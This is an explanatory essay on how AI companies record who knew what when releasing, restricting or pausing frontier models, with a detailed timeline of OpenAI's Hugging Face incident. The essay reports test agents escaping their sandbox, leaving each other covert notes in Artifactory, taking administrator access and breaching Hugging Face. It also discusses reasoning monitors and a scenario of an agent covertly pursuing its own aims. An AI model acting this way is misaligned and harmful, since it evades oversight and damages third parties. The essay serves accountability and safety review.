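# Recording what decision makers knew when an AI model was released, restricted or paused

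## Who decides to release or pause a model, and what documents the decision leaves

Companies that build the most capable AI models decide several times in each model's life whether to keep training it, let their own staff use it, or offer it to customers, and occasionally whether to stop. Many of them have published a safety framework, a policy that ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs and to the decision to release or pause it. Someone still has to apply these general rules to a particular model, using the evidence available at the time.

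A decision record is a document that people write when they decide to release, restrict or pause a model. It states what they decided, who made the decision, what information they based it on and their reasons. The decision owner is the named person who has the authority to make the decision and answers for it afterwards. The information set is the exact documents, results and warnings that the decision owner had been given by the time of the decision.

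Outsiders often consult these records because something has gone wrong. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court, regulator or board member reviewing a decision to let a model run starts by asking what particular people knew at the time, because such allegations depend largely on the answer.

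### Event time and awareness time

Every fact in such a review has two dates. Event time is when something happened, and awareness time is when a particular person learned of it.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that tests of its Astra model "over the past few days", together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The model had its abilities before anyone tested for them, the results came in over several days, and the company reached its conclusion on 6 August. The sentence attributes that conclusion only to "us", so it does not identify who reached it. A reviewer would want to know whether the chief executive saw the first results as they arrived or heard only the conclusion.

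OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, after further evaluations, the company believed Astra did meet its Critical threshold. This meant it believed that the model, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage.

Suppose someone now reviews a choice that OpenAI made about Astra in the middle of August. An as-of reconstruction, which is an account of what was known on a chosen date that excludes everything learned later, would include the first statement and leave out the second. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, would make the September finding seem as if it had been obvious in August. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out, would make the August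 choice look sensible or reckless depending on whether a breach followed. A contemporaneous record, which people make at the time of the decision and before they know its outcome, gives the reviewer more reliable evidence than memory for countering both biases.

Even with September left out, what was known on 6 August was already a reason to act by OpenAI's own practice. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy written to meet Californian and European rules, says that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

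### From test results to a final decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. It requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches High, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs every covered model through automated tests with indicative thresholds set in advance. Staff compile the results, with anything that should affect their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. A separate Safeguards Report describes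 how severe harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work, what risk remains and where the information is weak. After reviewing both reports, the group recommends deployment, requests more evaluation, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions.

That recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may also decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

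OpenAI's short clause on internal transparency matters most for a later reviewer, because it promises a record of the reports made to the Safety Advisory Group and of the group's decision and reasoning. That clause covers the advice, while other commitments cover the final decision. The company says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments, redacted or summarized where necessary. Under the governance framework, it also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification may no longer hold. Recording those conditions is unusually useful because it establishes in advance what would have been a reason to reconsider. But both commitments concern reasons given in the company's name. They don't require anyone to record which papers the chief executive had read, or whether a disagreement inside the advisory group was reported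 outside it.

The arrangement is also changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after the first Astra finding and after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September OpenAI was still classifying Astra under that framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which the post places under the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the 2025 text, the group reviewed each deployment in scope. Because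 the new wording is "may", a reviewer cannot assume that the group saw a given case, so the record has to show whether it did.

More stages also mean more decisions about models the public has not yet seen. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external release, although the most advanced systems often run inside the company first. Some researchers they cite suspect that companies largely lack internal governance of these decisions. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that there is consensus on what to do but practice lags behind it.

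Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions and oversaw the policy's implementation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined this version in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and could not establish whether the officer made the decisions or checked those made by others. A reviewer needs to know this to identify who owned a decision. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026 and built it around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, according to its page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026). A risk report can serve as a decision record only if it also names who made the decision and what information they based it on.

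Google DeepMind's published text gives outsiders less specific information. Stelling and colleagues scored its framework low on governance and found that it relies heavily on discretionary wording, such as the statement that mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary". Ziosi and colleagues count Google DeepMind among the few developers that have begun to use safety cases for particular risks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Outsiders can therefore see more of how the company argues that a model is safe than of who accepts the argument.

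### How much the published frameworks settle

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal, led by one of their co-authors, to apply risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it covers the criterion in moderate detail but with important gaps, and 100% if its coverage meets the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

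For each area, the study reports the median score, which describes the typical company, and a "peer ceiling", which combines the highest scores that any company reached on each criterion. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing clause for every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
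| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | 49% | 35% | 11% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 | 41% | 38% | 27% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 | 26% | 32% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 11 | 21% | 28% | 21% |

Governance, which covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks it afterwards, has by far the widest gap. One explanation the study offers is that companies can borrow governance from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. The gap is also wide because the strong clauses are scattered across companies. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, scores 90% for its management risk committee, Anthropic 75% for its risk officer, Microsoft 75% for naming risk owners and NVIDIA 75% for emergency procedures that include regular drills. The ceiling counts all these written provisions together, but no company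 has yet combined them, and none scores above 49% overall.

Within governance, the companies score highest for describing how they make go or no-go decisions, with nine of the twelve at 50% or more. They score much lower for saying who owns the risk, with eight at 25% or less, and seven score zero for internal audit. A reviewer reading a typical framework can therefore learn how the decision is made more easily than who is accountable for the result.

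These percentages measure published promises, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. According to the study, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public summary of tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The method also cannot distinguish a well-designed procedure from a poor one that the company describes fully. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write the framework of G42, which came second on governance. Anthropic's scores predate version 3. A median of 20% therefore means that an outsider who has only the framework can hold the typical company to very little, not that companies carry out a fifth of what they should.

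### Five kinds of document

Risk management standards require organisations to record the results of a risk assessment and review them at the appropriate level. Ziosi and colleagues say that justifying a deployment means documenting and validating the reasoning for it. They do not specify which document should contain that reasoning, because they leave recording and reporting out of their survey to keep its scope manageable. In practice, a decision can leave several kinds of document, each for different readers.

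A technical log is a file that a computer system writes automatically as it runs. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article in the Russian-language outlet The Insider, describes Control Room, an OpenAI system that gives every research job its own identifier. The software running the model requests permission from Control Room before it returns an answer, and Control Room denies the request if someone has stopped the job. A log of these requests would show when a job ran and, to within the system's delay of up to 35 seconds, when the order to stop took effect. It would establish what information existed on the company's machines, but other sources would have to establish whether any decision maker had looked at that information and why someone stopped the job.

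A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. It is good evidence that the company knew its contents by the day of publication, but poor evidence of what else the company knew. The company chooses what to redact and presents a single view, so the card may omit objections and rejected alternatives. A company that holds a model back may publish no card, leaving less public evidence about a decision to pause than about a decision to release.

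OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and calls them an aspiration. By November the company listed them among the processes it had introduced, and The Insider reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. A safety case lays out the argument and its evidence better than any other document on this list. But its writers set out to support a conclusion, and they include contrary evidence mainly where they answer it. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and may create a false sense of safety. For a reviewer asking what decision makers knew, the approval matters as much as the argument, because it shows who approved the text and when.

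Meeting minutes record who attended, which papers they were given and what they decided. Minutes of an advisory group or a board committee can show that a named person attended a meeting where a named report was considered, which the three documents above seldom do. Minutes tend to be brief, and they omit what people said beforehand in messages or informal conversations. If a chief executive decides alone, as OpenAI's framework permits, there are no minutes.

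The decision record is the only document whose purpose is to show together who made the decision, what information they had and why they decided as they did. It can be short and refer to other documents for detail. Decision records, the evidence and later changes, when linked and dated, form an audit trail that lets an outsider follow the decision. The decision record's weakness is that its writers are usually the people a reviewer may later judge. Three properties therefore need separate checks: integrity (nobody has altered the record since it was made), completeness (nothing that should be in it is missing) and fidelity (what it says about the decision is true). An unaltered memo can still omit an important warning or give a reason that wasn't the real one.

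A record's custodian is the person or body that holds it and controls access to it. Engineers may hold the logs, a safety team the reports, and the board's secretary the minutes. A reviewer who wants all the records may therefore have to ask several custodians, some of whom took part in the decision.

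## Information held in the company and knowledge held by the decision maker

After gathering the records from their custodians, a reviewer next works out whose knowledge they show. "The company knew" may mean that one engineer had noticed something odd, or that the person who approved the test had read the engineer's note and understood its implications. A reviewer can tell these apart by separating five states.

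Information is *held* when someone in the organisation has it, *sent* when someone has addressed it to the decision owner, *read* when the owner has taken in the content, and *understood* when the owner has seen what it implies for the decision. It is *available on request* when the owner did not have it but would have got it by asking.

| State | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
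|---|---|---|
| Held | A dated ticket, message or note written by a member of staff | Whether the information went any further |
| Sent | An email, a pager message or a meeting paper addressed to the owner | Whether the owner opened it, and whether a summary left out the warning |
| Read | A reply that takes up the content, or minutes of a discussion of it | Whether the owner saw why it mattered |
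| Understood | The owner's own dated account of what the finding meant, or conditions the owner attached because of it | Whether the owner's understanding was good enough for the decision |
| Available on request | A person who had the information and whom the owner could have reached in time | Whether the owner had any reason to ask |

If a monitoring tool writes a warning to a file that nobody opens, nobody holds the warning yet, so it has no awareness time.

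It is easiest to prove that the owner read a report when they did something with its content. A reply that disputes a particular paragraph is much better evidence than a log showing that the owner's account opened the report, since the owner could have closed it a minute later.

A New York Times investigation, republished as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describes emails that two employees sent to top OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If this account is right, the executives read the warning and understood it well enough to give a reason for rejecting it. The Times saw the messages, but its sources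 were anonymous, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes such concerns seriously. The employees also warned only about weak monitoring in general, so the executives had reason to ask questions but could not have learned from the emails how any particular model behaved.

### Who knew what before and after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, programs that work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The computers they ran on were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation.

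Weeks before the breach, agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the test computers could reach. OpenAI calls this improvised channel a message board. The dates below come from the technical report and OpenAI's summary of it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| What happened | Event time | Awareness time | Who was aware | What they decided |
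|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used the message board and reached the internet | First message on 12 May, internet access through Artifactory on 26 May | Late May | An internal team | OpenAI's account of May gives no decision |
| Agents probed the internal network during an ExploitGym run | By 27 June | 27 June | On-call response staff, who traced the activity to agents using the message board | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
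| Agents had administrator access to Artifactory | From 26 June | 5 July | Incident responders, while the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible | Took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, then rebuilt it |
| Cyber evaluations restarted | 7 July | 7 July | OpenAI's account of the restart names nobody | To resume testing |
| Hugging Face disclosed a breach | Breach from 11 to 13 July, disclosure on 16 July | By 17 July at OpenAI | OpenAI staff, as customers of Hugging Face | Asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
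| Internal Artifactory accounts behaved unusually | 19 July | 19 July, after an alert at 12:03 UTC | Security responders | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC |
| OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the breach | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Responders, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym altogether |

OpenAI's table of key events has close to 70 rows, and nearly all of them record when an agent did something. About five concern what OpenAI's monitoring or staff detected or did. The late-May observation, the 27 June alert, the 7 July restart and the 16 July disclosure appear only in the running text. Event times are enough for an engineer who wants to fix the security holes, but a reviewer judging the people involved also needs the delays, such as the nine days between the agents gaining administrator access and anyone at OpenAI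 finding out.

Even the published awareness times differ slightly. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists the company's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July. The technical report puts it on 17 July. The difference doesn't matter here, but a one-day error around 7 July could make a warning that came before the restart appear to have come after it, or the reverse.

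### Applying the five states

In late May, one team at OpenAI knew that models were reaching the internet, but OpenAI's account of that month does not say whether the team told anyone with authority over the tests. Press reports did not clearly separate the team's knowledge from the company's. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company "knew in late May", which is true only in the sense that someone there knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which are different failures because people must notice a sign before they can fail to act on it.

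By 27 June the on-call staff had learned much more. They had investigated an alert and correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, but they then advised against stopping the run. They may have thought a hacking test ought to produce this behaviour, trusted the barriers to hold, or never heard about the events of late May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company had published no employee's reasoning. Two sentences of that reasoning would have settled the question here. The word "advised" also suggests that somebody else had the authority to stop the run. That person may have received the full finding or only the conclusion that there was no need to stop, and a reviewer would have to see the message to know which.

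OpenAI's statement about 5 July is harder to classify. OpenAI says that "the existence of the improvised message board and the significance" of the agents' communication were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. If the leaders did not know the board existed, either nobody sent them the information or they did not read it. If they missed only the significance, they had read about the board but did not understand it. OpenAI's sentence covers both possibilities, which involve different people and need different remedies.

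The restart is the decision that most needs a person responsible for it. The responders had removed the credentials the agents had exploited and blocked the route they had used to become administrators. Rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the message board, but OpenAI describes this as a side effect. Someone who did not know about the board had no reason to check whether the agents would make another. The agents had made a new one by 8 July.

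Ten days after the restart, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of the breach. OpenAI says nobody there had yet connected its own tests with the attack. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI's responders had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own breach. Each company had held part of the evidence, and OpenAI made the connection that day by comparing the two parts.

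To notice trouble sooner, OpenAI has since extended the automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors were not running on the July evaluations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which the company replayed the July activity. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The company was testing its own system and already knew what to look for.

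In a real case in September, a model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. Both accounts can be true, since people may take hours to decide what to do about a problem they learned of within minutes. A timeline therefore needs to record when the decision was made separately from when people became aware of the problem.

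On 27 June the alert and the investigation both worked, but the finding either did not reach the leaders who dealt with the July outage or made no impression on them. Faster alerts would not have solved that problem. Other parts of OpenAI's plan address it more directly by setting rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes a pause the default when there is doubt, whereas in June the default was to let the run continue.

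### Two alerts that nobody connects

Information can also lose its value when it is split between people who each behave sensibly. An invented example shows by how much.

Suppose a serious problem occurs in 1 of every 200 test runs. One tool checks the network traffic in every run, and another checks the model's written reasoning. Each tool raises an alert in 90% of the runs with a serious problem and 5% of the runs without one. The alerts go to different teams, which do not compare them.

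Out of 80,000 runs, 400 have a serious problem. The network tool flags 360 of these and 3,980 of the 79,600 harmless runs. A team that sees one of these 4,340 alerts should put the chance of a serious problem at 360 in 4,340, or about 8%. The other tool flags 324 of those 360 problem runs and 199 of the 3,980 harmless ones. Someone who sees both alerts should put the chance at 324 in 523, or about 62%.

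The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a serious problem start at 1 to 199. An alert is 18 times as likely in a run with a serious problem as in a harmless one (90% divided by 5%), so one alert raises the odds to 18 to 199, and a second raises them to 324 to 199.

If the company's rule is to stop any run with more than a 25% chance of a serious problem, neither team will stop this one, even though both have assessed their own evidence correctly. The company as a whole has enough evidence to justify stopping, but nobody in it has reason to put the risk above 8%.

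Multiplying by 18 a second time is correct only if the tools' errors and detections are independent. Among harmless runs, a false alarm from one tool must not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Among problem runs, a correct detection by one must not make a correct detection by the other more likely. Real tools often fail this condition because they react to the same innocent cause, such as an unusually large download. If one tool's false alarm raises the other's false alarm rate from 5% to 50%, 1,990 harmless runs set off both tools, and the probability of a problem after two alerts is only about 14%. If the second tool copies the first, that probability is 8%, the same as after one alert.

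The 62% figure does not apply to OpenAI, because the late-May observation and the 27 June alert were not independent and people had looked into the behaviour each time. Both concerned agents using a message board in Artifactory. Someone who knew about both would have known that the behaviour had gone on for a month.

### Testing whether the owner understood

An owner who has every alert may still not understand what they mean together. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method for making a decision maker's understanding explicit so that others can assess it.

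A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Barrett and colleagues see two pressures weakening that link. Companies decide faster, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and they increasingly use AI to generate the documents, which can be coherent without any person understanding the subject. The concern applies especially to summaries. If one language model condenses a safety report for an executive and another drafts the executive's reply, the file will appear to show that the executive read and understood the report, when possibly no person thought about it at all. A smooth summary may also omit a strange detail that mattered, such as agents leaving each other notes.

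The method produces two documents. The Understanding Basis sets out what there is to understand, under four headings:

- the safety justification, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe to deploy;
- the system in its context;
- the decision itself, described so that a person can be accountable for it;
- the choice of frame, meaning why the decision was posed in this way and not another.

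The Understanding Basis must also justify why this is enough. Its argument must be coherent and supported by evidence. It should agree with other sources or explain why it doesn't. Its simplifications must be true enough for the decision. Barrett and colleagues call such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". They base their account of understanding partly on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that understanding includes being able to draw non-trivial conclusions from a body of information.

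In the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision maker claims to understand enough to make the decision and supports this claim by showing, for each of the four headings, that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also list what they do not understand and state whether it matters.

The day before the 7 July restart, someone could have tested these abilities by asking the restart's owner a few questions. What did the agents do to Artifactory? What else could they reach from there? What will they do after the rebuild when a task seems impossible? What would show that the repairs are inadequate? How would the plan change if a colleague reported that agents had been sending each other messages? An owner who had read only that engineers had fixed the flaw and rebuilt the service could have answered the question about Artifactory but would probably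 have struggled with the one about impossible tasks.

Barrett and colleagues worked through two scenarios. In the first, a fictional robotics company decides whether to let an AI coding agent write its product code, given the risk that the agent might covertly pursue its own aims. The second is the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they chose because the uncertainty and the stakes are both extreme. They were able to write the documents and devise the tests, and the work led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument for it.

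They have not yet given the tests to a decision maker. Nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands from someone who has rehearsed, or whether people who pass them decide better. An AI could also write the statement, so an assessor would learn more from asking the questions face to face. Twenty checks are far too many for an engineer on call at night, though not for a launch that a company has planned for months. Even a short version would help a later reviewer, because after an accident almost everyone understands the risk and few can say honestly how much they understood before.

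### Collective knowledge and deliberate ignorance in law

Courts have long had to decide what a company knows when its employees each know a part. One answer is to add the parts together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports required by law. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

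Other courts have been more reluctant. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an instruction that let jurors find a company had guilty knowledge by combining innocent pieces of information held by employees who may never have been in contact. Courts disagree partly because combining employees' knowledge works reasonably well for facts but badly for a state of mind, such as knowing that a claim is false. In the invented example, the company would be treated as knowing about both alerts, but not as believing that a serious problem was likely, because nobody there had put the alerts together and drawn that conclusion. Combining knowledge also would not show that the decision owner knew anything, since the doctrine concerns the company's liability.

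California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test some of these distinctions. The state's attorney general says that OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, and that the attack was therefore foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that the complaint also accuses the company of ignoring warning signs. No court has tested either allegation. The state might rely on what scattered employees had written down to show that OpenAI "knew", but it would need a person who received a warning to show that the company "ignored" one. Other states and senators from both parties have also demanded documents or answers from OpenAI.

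A separate doctrine, which American lawyers call wilful blindness, covers people who take care not to find out. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated the company as having known of the patent.

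An AI executive would come close to this if they suspected that test agents were reaching the internet and told staff to keep such things out of written reports, but not if they simply never thought to ask, however careless that was. The doctrine therefore covers only a small share of what leaders don't know. In most cases, they probably don't know something because nobody told them.

Staff may also keep quiet because they are afraid. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the breach. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they said in a joint letter that the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak" up. OpenAI told Forlini that the three had broken its rules on handling information, and it did not connect the dismissals with the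 breach. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, such fear would leave a reviewer little to find, because warnings that staff were afraid to write would not be in the company's files. The reviewer would have to interview staff or look for a drop in the number of concerns they raised.

### Does judging people by what they knew reward not looking?

If reviewers judge people only by what they knew, managers are safest knowing as little as possible. A manager who reads no incident tickets can truthfully say they didn't know about a problem, and so avoid the blame that a colleague who reads every ticket could face.

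A reviewer should treat not looking as a separate decision and judge it by what the person knew at the time, which avoids hindsight. The reviewer then asks whether the later choice was reasonable given what the decision maker knew, and separately whether it had been reasonable to know no more than that. An executive's decision to restart may be reasonable even if they should have found out more in the months before it. At OpenAI the earlier choices would include running cyber evaluations without the monitors that already covered many training runs and, if the Times is right, refusing two employees who had asked for better monitoring.

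Company law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, treats boards similarly. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of an ice cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board's minutes did not show that anyone had passed them on. The state's supreme court let the case proceed because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. The directors' ignorance did not protect them at that stage, because their job included making some effort to be informed.

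Nobody can ask about everything, so a reviewer also needs some idea of how much inquiry is enough. In the invented example, a team with one alert puts the risk at 8%. If it asks the other team, there is a 12% chance that the other tool flagged the run as well, which would raise the risk to 62%. Otherwise the risk falls to about 1%. Because one short question will change the estimate so much either way, a team that doesn't ask has little excuse. A sensible owner may skip a question that takes a week and would hardly ever change the decision.

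Punishing ignorance too severely makes staff forward everything, because they fear blame for holding anything back. An owner who receives all 4,340 alerts from the network tool will soon stop reading them. Forwarding only the runs that both tools flagged reduces the number to 523, but leaves out 76 of the 400 serious problems. A company has to choose between overloading the owner and leaving out some serious problems, and a reviewer can fairly ask whether anyone made that choice.

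By this standard, the leaders who handled the 5 July outage had good reason to ask what else agents had been doing in Artifactory. They had just learned of an administrator-level compromise, and on-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June. The answer might not have prevented the restart, because the staff who knew about the board in June had seen no need to stop.

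## What a decision record should contain

The contents of a decision record should depend on how someone who was not present for the decision will need to use it. For example, a reviewer of OpenAI's advice of 27 June has the advice but not the reasons for it.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) calls a decision record sufficient if its account of the decision is true and a later reader can do four things with only the record and the items it cites. The reader must be able to explain why the decision makers chose as they did, see how far others may rely on the decision, retrace it from the same material, and challenge it. The decision may still have been wrong, in which case a sufficient record helps a reviewer find the mistake.

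The idea draws on American administrative law, in which courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. Brandes applies the standard only to unsettled matters, which neither the plain facts nor the mechanical use of an agreed rule can resolve. An ordinary log entry is enough for anything else.

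### Ten questions and what a reader loses without each

Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses. To justify each question, Brandes considers a record that answers only the other nine and checks which uses fail. A question stays on the list if at least one use fails.

| Question | Uses that fail without an answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What did someone propose, and who proposed it? | Explain, retrace, challenge |
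| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, see limits |
| 3. What material did the decision makers consider? | Explain, retrace, challenge |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| 5. Which rule did they apply, and how? | Explain, retrace, challenge |
| 6. What did they decide, where does it apply and for how long? | All four |
| 7. What does the decision not establish? | See limits |
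| 8. What must stay true for the decision to hold? | See limits, challenge |
| 9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat? | Retrace |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge |

One of Brandes' invented records shows how the test works. A marketing team asks to use a photograph on its company's web page and in paid advertisements on social media. Reviewers allow only the web page, in three countries, for six months and without alterations, because the licence permits nothing more. Without question 3, a reader would not know to look at the licence. Without question 7, a colleague who sees the word "released" might assume the advertisements had been approved too. Without question 8, nobody would realise the permission lapses if the person in the photograph withdraws consent, and without question 10, that person would not know where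 to complain.

Question 2 is easy to skip, but it is where a writer records disagreement. A reader who knows that two of three experts objected will rely on the decision less. "No" is an acceptable answer to question 9 when it is true. If the result rested on someone's judgment, a reader is better off knowing that than assuming a calculation produced it.

The removal test shows that each question is useful but, as Brandes accepts, not that ten are enough. For an AI release, the ten questions leave out at least two things a reviewer would want to know: which options the decision owner rejected, and how likely the owner thought a bad outcome was. Question 3, about the material the decision makers considered, also doesn't separate what the owner read from what the owner was only sent.

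### What software can check

A company might try to enforce such a list with a form that rejects incomplete entries. Brandes wrote a template of this kind in June 2026, in a standard format that lets software check whether a file has all the required parts. Brandes then invented three sound records and made 164 copies of them, each with one defect, to find out what the template would miss.

The template rejected all 51 copies from which Brandes had deleted a whole required part, but it accepted the other 113. Of these, 60 left the answer to one of the questions blank, and 23 lacked a field needed only for their subject. The remaining 30 had parts that contradicted each other, for example because the record was dated ninety days after the decision. Three further checks caught all 113, but Brandes had designed them to find these defects. Brandes also chose the mix of defects, so the figure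 of 51 in 164 does not estimate how many faults such a template would catch in real records.

In the experiment, Brandes emptied one record as far as the template allowed. The template accepted it with all 19 fields that answer the ten questions blank. In another record, Brandes rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement. That record was full, specific and convincing, and it passed all four checks. Only a log that the decision maker had not written would have exposed the change.

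Another record contained only true statements, but the decision was wrong. The rule covered changes to a clinical trial after patients start to enrol, and the decision maker had applied it to a change made before enrolment began. No general check caught the error, but a careful reader could find it by applying the rule to the dates in the record. Software can therefore confirm that the parts of a record are present and consistent, but a reader has to judge whether the answers are specific enough to use, and checking fidelity requires evidence from outside the record.

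Brandes also faulted the template's five example records for using the same wording on how to challenge the decision, even though the records came from different fields, from disputed labels to software. People who must fill in many forms tend to reuse wording.

### Reasons that platforms actually gave

Brandes then applied the ten questions to real documents. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and to send those reasons, without personal data, to a public database. Brandes put the database's 396 platforms in random order and took one statement of reasons from each in turn until there were 25, nearly all from 2 November 2026.

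All 25 statements identified the platform that had made the decision and the restriction it had imposed. In 18, the platform's own words did not explain why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. On a stricter reading, this was true of 24. Brandes had expected most of the statements to explain this in full. One platform had typed "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another admitted that it did not know a date and had copied one in so that the upload would go through.

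None of the 25 included information on how to challenge the decision. This is weak evidence about the platforms, because the law requires them to give that information directly to the affected user, and the public database has no field for it.

The sample is very small compared with the 4.7 billion statements in the database. A language model graded the answers and Brandes checked the grades, without an independent human coder. Platforms also produce these statements in enormous numbers, while an AI company releases a few models a year and can spend days on each record, so its records are more likely to suffer from a lack of candour than from haste. Brandes did not test whether readers given a sufficient record understand or challenge a decision any better than readers given an ordinary one, so the case for the ten questions still rests on argument.

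### Earlier objections, reversibility and later changes

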